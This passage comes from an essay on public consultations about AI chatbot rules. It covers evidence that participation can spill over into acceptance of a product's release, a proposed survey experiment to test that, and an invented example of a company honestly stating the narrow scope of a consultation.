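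This may be because the villagers rightly valued having a say for its own sake, or because voting makes people think better of whatever they get, as critics of participation-washing fear. The experiment varied how people chose between projects and did not compare open agendas with closed ones. A village vote on a road also differs greatly from a survey of a thousand strangers about a chatbot, most of whose users never took part.

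Legal and political writers sometimes state the effect with more confidence than this evidence supports. Rahman writes that direct experience of governing increases trust and legitimacy even when people do not get the policy they wanted. That fits the Indonesian results, but Rahman is arguing for reforming American government agencies and gives no experimental figures.

Neither experiment varied the remit, so neither can confirm or rule out the spill-over. Researchers could test for it without much difficulty by describing the same chatbot to four groups of 1,000 people. The first group would read that the company had written the rules itself, and the second that a public panel had chosen them. The third would read about the same panel, but also that the company had not let it discuss whether to release the chatbot. The fourth would read about a panel that had been free to discuss the release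 and had approved it. Everyone would then be asked whether the company was right to adopt these rules and, separately, whether it was right to release the chatbot.

If the narrow panel raised approval of the release as well as of the rules, that would be evidence of spill-over. If the added sentence removed this effect, organisers would have an easy way to prevent it. A difference of about five percentage points between two groups of this size would be unlikely to arise by chance.

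The results would still concern perceived legitimacy only, not whether the company had the right to release its product.

### What a company could truthfully say

After a well-run narrow consultation, a company could make a claim like the following, in which all the details are invented.

"We asked 1,000 adults in Britain how our next chatbot should handle medical questions. We told them we planned to release it in May, after six months of clinical trials. Of the 940 who voted, 68% preferred the rule we have now adopted, and we have not changed its wording. We did not ask them whether to build the chatbot, when to release it or what data to train it on. Our board decided those matters. Sixty-two participants raised them anyway, and we have published their comments."

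Such a statement identifies the people who voted, so readers will not mistake them for humanity or for all the chatbot's users. It includes the turnout because people who reject a product may not vote, and the percentages would not show their absence. Readers can see from the release date what the participants were assuming, and they can get a first idea from the unprompted comments of whether the missing question mattered to the participants.

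The company could add that its rule has a better claim to acceptance than one chosen by its staff alone, as long as the vote was binding. If the staff kept the final say, the company should claim only that it took advice. It could not truthfully say that the public had approved the chatbot or that the chatbot was under democratic control. It also could not cite the 68% to a parliamentary committee considering whether to delay the release, because some of those people may have wanted a delay too.
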